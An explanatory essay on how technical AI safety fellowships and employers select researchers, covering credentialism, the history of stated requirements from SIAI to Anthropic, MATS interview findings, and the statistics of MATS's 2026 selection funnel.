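# Entry requirements for technical AI safety research: skills, credentials and motivation

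## What an entry requirement is, and what stands in for it

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on AI systems that aims to keep them from behaving in harmful ways. AI governance has a similar aim but works through law, policy and institutions. People who want to do technical safety research usually have to convince a selector that they can program, that they know machine learning (ML, the methods by which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules), and that they care about reducing the risks from advanced AI. Selectors can rarely observe any of these directly, so they infer them from degrees, job histories, papers, references and test scores.

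Technical AI safety research ranges from experiment to theory, according to *AI safety technical research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours. At the empirical end, for example, the non-profit METR tests whether new models have dangerous capabilities. At the theoretical end, Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. The work also includes engineering, which is easy to underrate. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to explain in human terms why models do what they do, wrote that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. This was in a comment on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues published in 2024 for MATS, a large research fellowship based mainly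 in Berkeley and London.

The usual way into the field is a fellowship, a fixed-term and normally funded research placement under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such fellowships that year. It also reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's unpublished research. Other people take a job at an AI company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, at a small non-profit, or at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some do a PhD first, and a few work as independent researchers on grants. Requirements differ between these routes. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads, who propose projects and set direction, have a PhD, but many of the people who carry out the research don't need one.

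### One advertisement, line by line

Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!*, for example, advertised three to six months of fully funded research with partners such as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Applications closed on 31 December 2024. The organisers listed four things that "ideal candidates" would have, most with an example in brackets. Listings sites, including Opportunity Desk, still carry another version of the criteria with considerably stricter examples.

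| What the candidate should have | Evidence suggested by Impact Academy | Evidence suggested in the Opportunity Desk copy |
|---|---|---|
| Programming ability | More than one year of relevant professional experience | More than one year of software engineering at a leading tech firm |
| Background in ML | Full-semester university courses, significant research projects, or publications | A first-author ML research paper |
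| Excellence | Outstanding achievements in academics or other areas | 99th-percentile results in standardised STEM tests, such as olympiads or graduate entrance exams |
| Interest in research that reduces risks from advanced AI | None | None |

The difference between a requirement and its stand-in is clearest for programming. The research requires someone who can program, and a year of programming employment is a stand-in that a selector can quickly check on a CV. Some people still program poorly after a year in the job, and others learn to program well without ever being employed.

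The example given for an ML requirement strongly affects who can meet it. Impact Academy joined its examples with "or", so university courses alone might be enough, while the stricter wording gives a first-author paper as its only example. The underlying ability is nearly the same in both, but a great many final-year students could show the courses and very few could show the paper.

The line about excellence is also odd, because a track record is evidence of some other quality, and the organisers did not say which. They presumably meant general ability or the habit of finishing difficult things.

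Neither wording gives an example of evidence for interest in reducing risks. The omission is understandable, because evidence is informative when people who have a quality can produce it more easily than people who lack it, and anybody can write "I am interested in AI safety" on a form. The advertisement was also vague about which risks it meant. When the organisers posted it on the forum LessWrong, as *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, one reader complained that it did not separate existential risk from near-term worries such as bias and censorship. The organisers replied that they would state their scope in future. Until they did, two applicants could both honestly claim the interest but want to work on quite different problems.

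How binding was any of this? "Please apply even if you do not meet all qualifications!", Impact Academy wrote, and added that competitive candidates might excel in some areas while still developing in others. The copy on Opportunities for Africans, another listings site, does contain conditions with no give in them, but they concern age and the calendar: applicants had to be 18 by January 2025, and free to work full time for at least three months from February or March. Everything about skill was negotiable. (The same copy welcomes candidates from regions with little AI safety research, which sits awkwardly beside a year at a leading tech firm as the model of programming experience.)

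### Proxies, credentials and credentialism

A requirement is an ability or attitude that a person needs for the work. A preference helps, but other strengths can make up for its absence. All four lines of the fellowship's list were preferences, regardless of how applicants read them. A proxy is an observable fact, such as a test score, a degree or a folder of public code, that a selector uses in place of an ability they cannot see. A credential is a proxy that an institution has conferred or certified. Degrees, job titles, peer-reviewed papers and completed fellowships are credentials, but a folder of public code is not.

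"Credentialism" needs more careful definition, because some definitions settle the argument in advance. The Conversation's *what is credentialism* traces the concept to social scientists of the 1970s and describes an ideology that puts formal educational credentials above other ways of understanding human ability. LibreTexts' *The Credentialized Society*, a sociology text, defines it neutrally as the common practice of relying on credentials in hiring or in assigning status. That definition is too neutral for the term to work as a criticism, since it applies to every selector who gives a degree any weight.

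*Credentialism* (Wienclaw, 2021) better distinguishes justified credential requirements from unjustified ones. For Wienclaw, a requirement is justified when the job uses the education behind the credential. It is credentialism when the education is unrelated to the job and the employer demands it in order to exclude people. Her clearest example of credentialism is a programmer whose employer had rewarded him for outstanding work over several years, then nearly dismissed him after discovering that he had no degree. Her example of a justified requirement involves a television character who had audited all of a medical school's coursework but had no clinical training, which is a sensible reason to keep him away from patients.

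However, her test fits research selection rather badly. It depends partly on motive, and an overworked reviewer who sorts applications by university may not want to exclude anybody. Also, an education can predict good work even if the person doesn't use it on the job. A physicist may never again use the physics in her thesis, but finishing it may still be decent evidence that she can carry a long project through. Both problems go away if we define credentialism as giving credentials more weight in selection than their power to predict good work justifies.

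Using a degree as evidence is then not automatically credentialism. Whether it is in a given case is an empirical question that depends on what else the selector knows. A degree may be strong evidence when the selector has only a CV, and almost worthless once the selector has seen years of the person's work, which is why Wienclaw's programmer is such an easy case. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a practitioner's advice to newcomers, calls degrees "credentialist" and adds that really cool papers serve the same function. Papers are credentials as much as degrees are, but credentialism lies in giving either too much weight.

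### Three applicants

Some invented applicants will show how the definition applies. They are plausible, since Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, an advertisement for another fellowship, describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate to a physics PhD to a software engineer with twenty years of experience.

A self-taught engineer may have strong public code and no degree. Her code is a closer proxy for programming ability than a year of employment, because a selector can read it. If she has reproduced a published ML paper, her code is evidence of ML ability too. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team once offered this as a rough test for research engineers, allowing a few hundred hours for a typical paper. A selector who reads the code and then rejects her for lacking a degree is practising credentialism, unless the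 degree predicts something that the code does not. It might, since code is poor evidence of whether she can choose a good research question. A selector with two thousand applications who never opens the code is harder to judge. Reading a repository properly might take an hour, while a CV takes a minute, so some loss of accuracy may be justified. Coding agents add a further difficulty, because a polished repository is no longer good evidence that the applicant wrote the code herself.

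If the work needs ML, rejecting the physicist who has a PhD but no ML is not credentialism, because he lacks the ability itself. Selectors can reasonably disagree about whether he must have it on the first day. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, and yams and colleagues estimate that strong experimenters from outside AI safety can need six months or more of retraining. That is a small part of the five years an employer might expect to keep someone, but it would take up all of a three-to-six-month fellowship. The same knowledge can therefore be a requirement for the fellowship and only a preference for the permanent job, even though one would expect an entry-level programme to require less. It would be credentialism to accept him because a doctorate in any subject looks impressive.

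The last case is a candidate with an ML PhD and no interest in safety. She meets every item on the fellowship's list except the one for which the organisers suggested no evidence, so a selector who works from the CV alone will rank her near the top. Whether that is a mistake depends on the role. According to 80,000 Hours, some engineering posts need little knowledge of AI safety. Fellowships, however, aim to bring people into the field, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that weakly committed participants may be less likely to stay, though a programme has more effect when it does win one of them over. Credentialism can let a candidate in, as it does here if the selector is too impressed by the doctorate to ask whether her lack of interest matters. A selector who has considered that question and takes her anyway is not guilty of it.

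### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Requirements depend on the job, and research teams contain several jobs. From 31 interviews with senior people in the field, yams and colleagues identified three types of contributor, but warned that few people fit purely into one. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who runs many experiments quickly and learns from each. A Connector originates research ideas and links theory to relevant experiments. An Amplifier is a manager or communicator who makes other researchers more productive and has enough technical knowledge to be useful.

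The Global AI Safety Fellowship's list mostly describes an Iterator. That was defensible in 2024, when most organisations wanted Iterators, and it was also the easy choice because Iterators are comparatively simple to identify on paper. yams and colleagues argue that if two postdocs have spent equal time in academia and written papers of equal quality, the one with substantially more papers is the better Iterator. They found no similar shortcut for Connectors. A few interviewees thought that programming tests or measures of general intelligence would be enough, but the most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

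This matters more if demand shifts. MATS held 23 further interviews in late 2025, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed the same shift in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The skill interviewees considered most essential and elusive was perhaps research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and decide what to do next without constant guidance, and a year at a tech firm is weak evidence of it.

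### Correlation, variance explained and AUC

Judging a proxy takes some arithmetic. Suppose seven people apply to a fellowship and take a coding test marked out of 100. The fellowship accepts four, and their mentors later rate their work out of ten.

| Applicant | Test score | Decision | Mentor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | accepted | 7 |
| B | 70 | accepted | 8 |
| C | 65 | rejected | – |
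| D | 60 | accepted | 5 |
| E | 50 | accepted | 6 |
| F | 45 | rejected | – |
| G | 30 | rejected | – |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Four accepted and three rejected applicants make twelve pairs. A and B each outscored all three rejected applicants, which gives six pairs where the accepted applicant scored higher. D and E each outscored F and G but not C, which gives four more. The AUC is therefore ten out of twelve, or about 0.83. A test unrelated to the decision would have an AUC of around 0.5, and a test that perfectly separated accepted from rejected applicants would have an AUC of 1.

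Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Among the four fellows, the higher scorers tended to get the higher ratings, with a couple of swaps in the order, and the correlation is 0.6. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, 0.36, which means that about 36% of the spread in ratings goes along with the test scores and the other 64% does not. "Explained" here does not mean that skill at the test caused the ratings. Because the rating comes after the test, the correlation also measures predictive validity, which is how well something measured at application predicts later performance.

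If the ratings are instead 7 for A, 5 for B, 8 for D and 6 for E, the correlation falls to zero. The AUC stays at 0.83, because it depends only on whom the fellowship accepted. A test can therefore closely match the selectors' decisions without predicting how well people do the work.

MATS (2026) found something similar when it analysed its own selection. A programming test from CodeSignal predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlation with mentors' ratings was about zero. The two results describe very different groups. For one cohort, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* starts from 1,296 completed applications for the admission result and 93 fellows with ratings for the other. A correlation weakens when everyone in the sample has already passed a selection. All the application information together did better than the test, accounting for 8%,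 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in successive cohorts. (MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", which two of the three figures exceed.) Taking the square root, 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Mentors' ratings are also a proxy for good research, which may take years to recognise.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports scoring a perfect 600 on the same test and getting no offer from MATS, while acquaintances got in with 500 or even 480. The writer infers that many mentors do not weigh the score heavily. That may be true, but an AUC of 0.75 still leaves about a quarter of pairs in which the rejected applicant did better. A programme that rejects nearly everyone will also reject most of its perfect scorers, however much its mentors value the test.

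## What programmes and employers have asked for, from the 2000s to 2026

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the few organisations that paid people to work on the dangers of advanced AI in the early 2000s. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the people it hoped to hire in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", an essay from around 2002. A seed AI is a program that can improve its own design, and the institute then expected to write one. Readers remember several pages on why even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough, followed by a statement that the team would probably work in Java. Some later said the essay had put them off approaching the institute.

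By about the end of 2009 the institute had become more welcoming. Its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* invited anyone who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Management experience, extraversion and "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" were bonuses. The organisers encouraged people to apply because glancing at an extra application takes little effort and missing a capable applicant would be a big loss.

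For its core research team, though, the institute wanted mathematicians. Yudkowsky had come to think that building a safe AI was not mainly a coding problem, and that anyone who understood how to do it could write the code in plain C. Around 2012 the institute's plans called for "superhero mathematicians", people with roughly the ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who were also altruistic, trustworthy and too committed for a hedge fund or Google to lure away. The institute suspected that almost no one met this description, so it proposed looking for mathematical ability first, because that seemed the hardest trait to teach, and then training people in the rest.

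Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, written mostly in 2015, explained why mathematics mattered so much to MIRI. MIRI was then studying problems that nobody could solve even in simplified settings, so its work looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". Soares also thought it imprudent to build very capable systems from methods that seem to work for reasons nobody understands, and he wanted a theory of general intelligence first.

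One of his examples is a computer program that contains both a small world and an agent choosing between three actions. The agent is a fixed part of a fixed program, so it will only ever output one action, and it's unclear what it would mean for it to output another. This is a problem for the obvious way to find the best action, which is to work out what would follow from each and compare the results. Being a better programmer doesn't help, because nobody knows what the code should compute.

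The reading list follows from problems like that. Soares recommended starting with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then moving on to decision theory, game theory and provability logic (the mathematics of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs). For practical ML he suggested a single online course. The emphasis on mathematics was not new, since MIRI announced the guide as a replacement for an earlier list called "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers".

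According to Soares, researchers generally joined the team in two ways. Some attended a workshop and got to know the staff, while others made progress on the research agenda on their own and sent in the result. The quickest way to start contributing, he wrote, was to solve an open problem from the institute's forum. This was a direct test that someone without a degree could pass, but it required a lot of private study beforehand, which presumably favoured people who had the time.

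MIRI's later additions to the guide show a change of direction. In 2016 the institute added a second research agenda, focused on ML. By March 2019 it was advising people with a computer science or software background to apply for engineering jobs, and said they did not need to be familiar with its research beforehand. In June 2022 it wrote that it was hiring less, and referred questions about getting involved to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

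### From mathematics to engineering

In 2018, 80,000 Hours published an entry guide specifically for engineers, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, to accompany a podcast with the ML engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. Its premise was that coding experiments and ML prototypes suit some safety questions better than abstract mathematics does. According to the guide, a software engineer might already be ready to apply with a technical bachelor's degree "or comparable experience", enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in AI safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

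The criteria for ML engineers were the same, except that candidates also needed experience implementing and debugging ML algorithms. 80,000 Hours thought that a good software engineer could acquire this with 200 or more hours of focused work. It advised candidates to choose one subfield, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild a few of the basic algorithms, rather than try to read everything. Ideally, they would first ask the team they hoped to join whether the plan made sense. At this stage, they didn't need to do novel research or work on safety.

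Ziegler, the worked example, could program well in January 2018 but knew only basic ML, so he asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. He and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. They read 20 to 30 papers at around two hours each, or 40 to 60 hours out of perhaps 240. They spent much of the rest getting a handful of algorithms to work, which took two to ten days each. Ziegler then interviewed at OpenAI and got the job.

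This is weaker evidence for the six-week route than it first appears. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, introduce Ziegler as having just dropped out of an ML PhD at Stanford. He may well have known only the basics, but he had got through one of the more competitive admissions processes in the subject. He could also get advice directly from the team's leader. A web developer without either advantage might do the same six weeks of work and get a different result.

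A few months later, Irving and Askell of OpenAI appealed to people who knew no ML in their paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were working on debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the systems only for winning, so the method depends on honest arguments beating dishonest ones in front of real judges. Whether they do is partly a question about human psychology.

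AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles. They had already tried this informally on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and the honest debater didn't notice, so the judge believed the liar. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could interrupt throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two informal games are weak evidence, as Irving and Askell recognised, but the problem is familiar to people who design experiments on human subjects. For that reason, Irving and Askell wanted collaborators with "a solid background in experimental social science", and they announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists full time.

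Jobs of this kind stayed rare, and in practice they suited quantitative researchers who could already program. The early interviews for one such post at DeepMind reportedly covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not human-subject research. The case for doing without ML was also temporary. Irving and Askell wanted human debaters because ML was too primitive to supply artificial ones, and they expected the human and ML research to merge as systems improved. Once a language model can argue a case, someone on the project needs to know how to run it.

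The appeal for engineers came from Anthropic, an AI company then in its first year. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021) traced the need to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was not dangerous itself, but it might already have some of the faults that would make a more capable system dangerous. If so, fixing them in GPT-3 could help with fixing them later, and researchers who had only been able to predict problems could now run experiments. Those experiments needed custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work on anything that large.

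Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could write a substantial pull request for a major ML library, or get to that point with a month or two of effort. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which its maintainers review before accepting.) When Jones advertised the same jobs on a mailing list for women in ML, he explained that "this is what all our research reduces to". His hard requirements were that a candidate be a great software engineer and easy to get on with, and everything else was "very much nice-to-haves".

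He supported this by pointing out that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. That describes only the people Anthropic had chosen, so it doesn't show whether those it turned down would have done worse. But the pull-request test does have the advantage of closely resembling what Jones and his colleagues spent their days doing.

Some replies came from people whom the appeal left out. One self-taught web programmer, who had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into ML or AI safety, wrote that the community kept calling the situation an emergency while implying that only a 99th-percentile programmer in the Bay Area could help. Redwood Research had recently received 500 applications for an ML training camp. It expanded the camp from 20 places to 30 but still turned away 94% of applicants, including many who seemed "very promising and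 competent". The shortage was therefore of engineers who could already do the work. Jones had planned a companion article on how to reach that level, but found the subject much harder than he expected and recommended 80,000 Hours' advice for the time being.

The simplest explanation for why the stated requirements changed so much in so few years is that new kinds of research became possible. Without a system worth experimenting on, safety research consists largely of definitions and proofs, which mathematicians are good at. GPT-3 and its successors gave researchers something to test. Another explanation is that the employers changed. By 2021 several of the main employers were companies that trained large models, and a safety team inside such a company needs people who can work in its code, regardless of which research matters most.

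If the second explanation is right, the field might be undervaluing theorists, since mathematical talent could be as useful as ever but have fewer people offering to pay for it. However, MIRI had no commercial model to maintain and a strong prior commitment to theory, and by 2018 it too was recruiting software engineers. This suggests that employers' commercial needs are not the full explanation. All of these texts are recruiting material or careers advice. They show whom organisations hoped to attract, but none includes evidence on whether people who met the description went on to do better research than people who didn't.

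### What recent postings require

The mandatory requirements in recent postings are less demanding than this history might suggest. Anthropic advertised May and July 2026 cohorts of its fellowship, which pays people to do four months of empirical safety research under its staff. MATS (2026) recruited for a twelve-week programme that summer, and MATS Research has since advertised another for January to April 2027, with applications closing on 6 September 2026. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a small non-profit, advertised one job in formal verification, the discipline of proving mathematically that code behaves as specified. The foundation wants to replace neural networks with AI-written code that has been verified in this way.

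| Posting | Mandatory | Preferred | Degree | ML experience | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship, May and July 2026 | Fluent Python; four months full time; permission to work in the US, UK or Canada | Strong technical background; quick implementation; clear communication; open-source work | None stated | A plus, especially empirical research projects and work with language models | None stated |
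| Anthropic full-time roles, general policy | A bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Depends on the role | Bachelor's in a related field, or equivalent experience | Depends on the role | Depends on the role |
| MATS, summer 2026, technical applicants | No particular skill | Knowledge of the field at the level of an introductory course; research experience; strong motivation | None stated, but research "generally at a postgraduate level" | "Helpful but not required" | None stated |
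| MATS Research, winter 2027, technical applicants | No particular skill | Strong reasoning and research potential, with details by track | None stated | Not required | None stated |
| Beneficial AI Foundation, formal verification | Nothing marked as mandatory | Significant verification experience; strong programming; independence; concern about advanced AI | "Ideally with PhD", or extensive work in the field | A liking for ML | None stated |

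Python is the only technical skill that any of these postings requires. Anthropic's legal condition, which has nothing to do with research ability, may well exclude more people than the Python requirement does. Anthropic cannot sponsor visas for fellows, so even an excellent programmer is ineligible without permission to work in one of three countries. MATS, by contrast, accepts all nationalities and reports that roughly half its fellows are international. Location already mattered in 2021, when an engineer in Ukraine asked Jones whether Anthropic might allow remote work and learned that it was unlikely for the foreseeable future.

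None of the postings requires a publication, but having one can help. In its advice to applicants, MATS lists publications, blog posts, open-source projects and other substantial research contributions as outputs that mentors look for, so a blog post or a repository can partly substitute for a paper. MATS also advises applicants to improve their ML engineering, although it does not require ML experience.

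MATS welcomes technical people without ML experience, yet its ideal applicant for summer 2026 had previous technical research experience, "generally at a postgraduate level". These don't strictly conflict, because MATS would count research in mathematics, physics or neuroscience as well as ML. A physicist with a doctorate and no ML experience fits both descriptions. The preference for research experience is harder to reconcile with MATS's stated interest in talent that "traditional pipelines" overlook, since people with postgraduate research experience have mostly been through one. A self-taught engineer may have been overlooked in the way MATS means, but she is further from the ideal than the physicist.

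When places are scarce, a programme's description of its ideal applicant can also affect who gets in, even if it isn't a requirement. MATS has put its acceptance rate at about 4–7%. If 1,000 people applied for 50 places and 200 of them matched the ideal description, the programme could fill every place four times over without considering anybody else. MATS doesn't select so mechanically, and it lists undergraduates with exceptional research potential among its past fellows. Still, "not required" means only that applicants without ML experience are eligible, and gives no indication of how often they are accepted.

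Anthropic's posting has a similar tension. It offers funding and mentorship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience", then lists several kinds of ML experience that strong candidates may have. That experience matters because the fellowship lasts only four months, or about 690 hours of full-time work. A fellow who first needed the 200 hours of ML practice that 80,000 Hours recommended in 2018 would spend nearly a third of that time on it, in a programme where over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. Coding assistants may have shortened the preparation since then, but a mentor choosing between two otherwise equal applicants still has reason to take the one who can start at once.

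Anthropic states no degree requirement for fellows, but for full-time roles it wants at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". Over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. A fellow without a degree would have to qualify through equivalent experience, and four months of good work seen by Anthropic's own researchers would presumably count towards that. Similarly, the Beneficial AI Foundation would accept extensive verification work in place of a PhD.

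Anthropic and MATS both encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. SIAI's old reason for doing so still holds in part, because missing a capable person does as much harm as it ever did. But while an extra application takes little time to read when a few dozen arrive, a programme with thousands of applicants has to skim, and a hurried reader is most likely to misjudge the unusual candidates the encouragement is meant to reach. Applying also takes up the applicant's time. MATS shortened its summer 2026 form so that most people would finish in one or two hours, but those who advance face reference checks and interviews, and possibly coding and work tests, depending on the mentors they choose.

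### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice tried to find out what organisations want by interviewing them rather than reading their job postings. Yams and colleagues used 31 interviews from early 2024 to rank the types of contributor that each kind of organisation most wanted.

| Type of organisation, 2024 | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
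| Small technical safety organisations (fewer than 10 full-time staff) | Iterators | ML engineers |
| Growing technical safety organisations (10 to 30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Fast experimenters rank first everywhere except in the growing organisations, which wanted managers and communicators most. A founder can keep track of six people's experiments but probably not twenty-five people's, so a growing organisation needs somebody to coordinate the work. Connectors, who originate research ideas, appear only once, in second place. MIRI's superhero mathematician was more or less a Connector, so Connectors went from being the most sought-after kind of researcher to one of the least in about a decade.

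For the second round, in the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It chose their organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. John Teichman alone conducted the interviews, analysed the material and wrote the report. This round also covered governance, though most interviews were about technical work. MATS describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". The 2024 rankings, such as "Iterators, then Amplifiers", are also impressions rather than vote counts from a representative sample.

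A reader asked MATS how well the 2024 findings had held up. MATS had not formally checked, but thought that the three types were still sound and the emphasis had shifted. It said that so few organisations had wanted Connectors because most start with one, who has a new agenda to pursue, and everyone else then runs experiments within that agenda. By late 2025, the prospect of automated experiments had led AI companies to look for people who were both Iterator and Connector, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

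The main finding of the second round was that many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but too few senior people can supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before mentoring quality falls, and an organisation that grows too quickly risks overwhelming its few senior researchers. Interviewees described this as a limit even where funding existed. Employers respond with what MATS calls "hyper-selectivity", hiring people who need minimal supervision. These are typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute straight away.

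A larger budget doesn't remove the limit on supervision unless it can buy another supervisor. A team with three senior researchers, each able to supervise two juniors properly, has six supervised places. Once these are full, even a brilliant seventh junior would take attention away from the other six. The team can sensibly hire a merely good senior researcher instead, who would add to the output by working independently and might supervise two more people.

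An employer in this position is asking for independence, which is a different requirement from programming or ML knowledge. Most of the fellowship postings above don't list it as a condition, but the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is hiring for a job, does want somebody who is self-motivated and enjoys working fairly independently. Independence is hard to observe from outside, so employers put great weight on references from people who have worked with the candidate.

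The shortage is likely to perpetuate itself. Researchers usually learn to work independently by first working under someone, so if every employer hires only people who can already do so, someone else has to train them. Fellowships now do much of this training, but they rely on the same senior people. MATS's mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and similar organisations, so the time they spend with fellows is often time they could have spent with junior colleagues. MATS relieves some of the pressure on mentors by giving each fellow a research manager, who holds regular check-ins and helps with stalled projects.

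The employers' account calls for some caution. MATS found that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, but it runs a fellowship and depends on donations. That doesn't make the finding wrong. The interviewees also have an interest, since employers in many industries would like to hire people whom somebody else has trained. A trained employee can leave and take the benefit along. In an interview, employers who can't supervise any more juniors would sound rather similar to those who would rather not pay to train them. The study's interviews can't distinguish the two, though some larger organisations fit neither description because they had the capacity to grow but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

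MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, so entry requirements have not kept most of them out. That figure includes people who finished years ago, when fewer graduates were competing for jobs, and it covers only the small fraction of applicants MATS selected. Everyone else could still find it very hard to enter the field.

MATS Research found that the large AI companies also separate safety research from what it calls production implementation. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers build them into products, where a change that reduces harmful outputs mustn't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This is compatible with Jones's 2021 statement that Anthropic drew no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, because he was describing people who wrote the software for their own experiments, and they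 would all count as researchers in the later division.

Implementation normally requires senior software skills that take years in industry to develop, and the companies tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know their systems. For these jobs, years of professional experience are fairly close to the requirement itself, since outsiders have little chance to practise on production codebases like these. Even for other jobs, interviewees wanted people who could navigate large codebases, understand existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. A fellow who spends three months on a small project of her own may get little practice at these skills.

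Interviewees told MATS that three-month projects often fail to show whether researchers are independent or do well only under close supervision. About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on for a further 6 to 12 months, after a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. The programme expects them to work with "high autonomy" during that period.

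## How one fellowship turns 2,200 applications into 126 offers

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and offered places to 126 people (5.7%). In earlier rounds, each stream, meaning one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, reviewed its own applicants. This time MATS reviewed everyone centrally first, and most applicants never reached a mentor.

Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the same analysis of MATS data that found CodeSignal scores unrelated to mentors' ratings. The analysis is unsigned, dated 10 May 2026 and published on a different site from MATS's main one. It reads like an internal working document, since the writer had anonymised records of every applicant and recommends changes for the next round. Its technical notes cite an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did some of the work. MATS's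 *Summer 2026*, on the main site, confirms the outline: 120 fellows, 100 mentors and several rounds of assessment. The 5.7% offer rate also falls within the 4–7% that MATS gives in its advice to applicants. But those pages don't give the stage-by-stage numbers or the scoring formula.

The analysis also contradicts itself. Its text gives the number of people who reached the mentors as about 600, but its table of the stages gives 804. The text of MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* describes a floor below which mentors essentially never picked anyone, but its table shows that they picked 19% of the people in the lowest-scoring tenth. The tables are the safer guide because they are closer to the data.

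### From the form to the offer

In Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks (broad research areas such as Empirical or Theory). A language model then screened out 212 applicants, about one in ten, who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

In Stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a single score and mostly advanced the highest scorers. In Stage 3, applicants chose streams, and the mentors of those streams reviewed the applicants, often with interviews or work tests. Each stream then ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

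| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or otherwise taken further | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

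The 63 people with a ranking but no offer went on a waiting list. Of the 2,077 applicants who didn't get an offer, 1,399 (about two-thirds) left at a stage where a language model did the grading. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants from using a language model to write any part of the form unless a particular test allows it. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, in summer 2026 MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Holding applicants to a different rule is defensible because an essay written by a model reveals little about the applicant, while a model's grade could still be accurate.

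It is hard to tell how accurate the Stage 1 model was. Besides screening applicants, it rated how well each one suited individual streams, on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors saw these ratings but made their own decisions. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the ratings with outcomes for 9,143 pairings of an applicant and a stream. When a stream ranked an applicant, the model had recommended that applicant 97.7% of the time.

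That is less impressive than it sounds, because the model recommended 91% of all the pairings. The same number of random recommendations would have caught about 91% of the rankings. The finer grades did carry some information. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants marked "strong advance", 2.1% of those marked "lean advance" and 0.7% of those the model advised against. Even this may overstate the model's accuracy, since its advice could have influenced the mentors. The comparison also leaves out applicants who never reached Stage 3, so it can't show whether the model wrongly screened people out at the start.

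The odds varied between tracks:

| Track chosen | Applied | Reached stream review | Ranked | Offered | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
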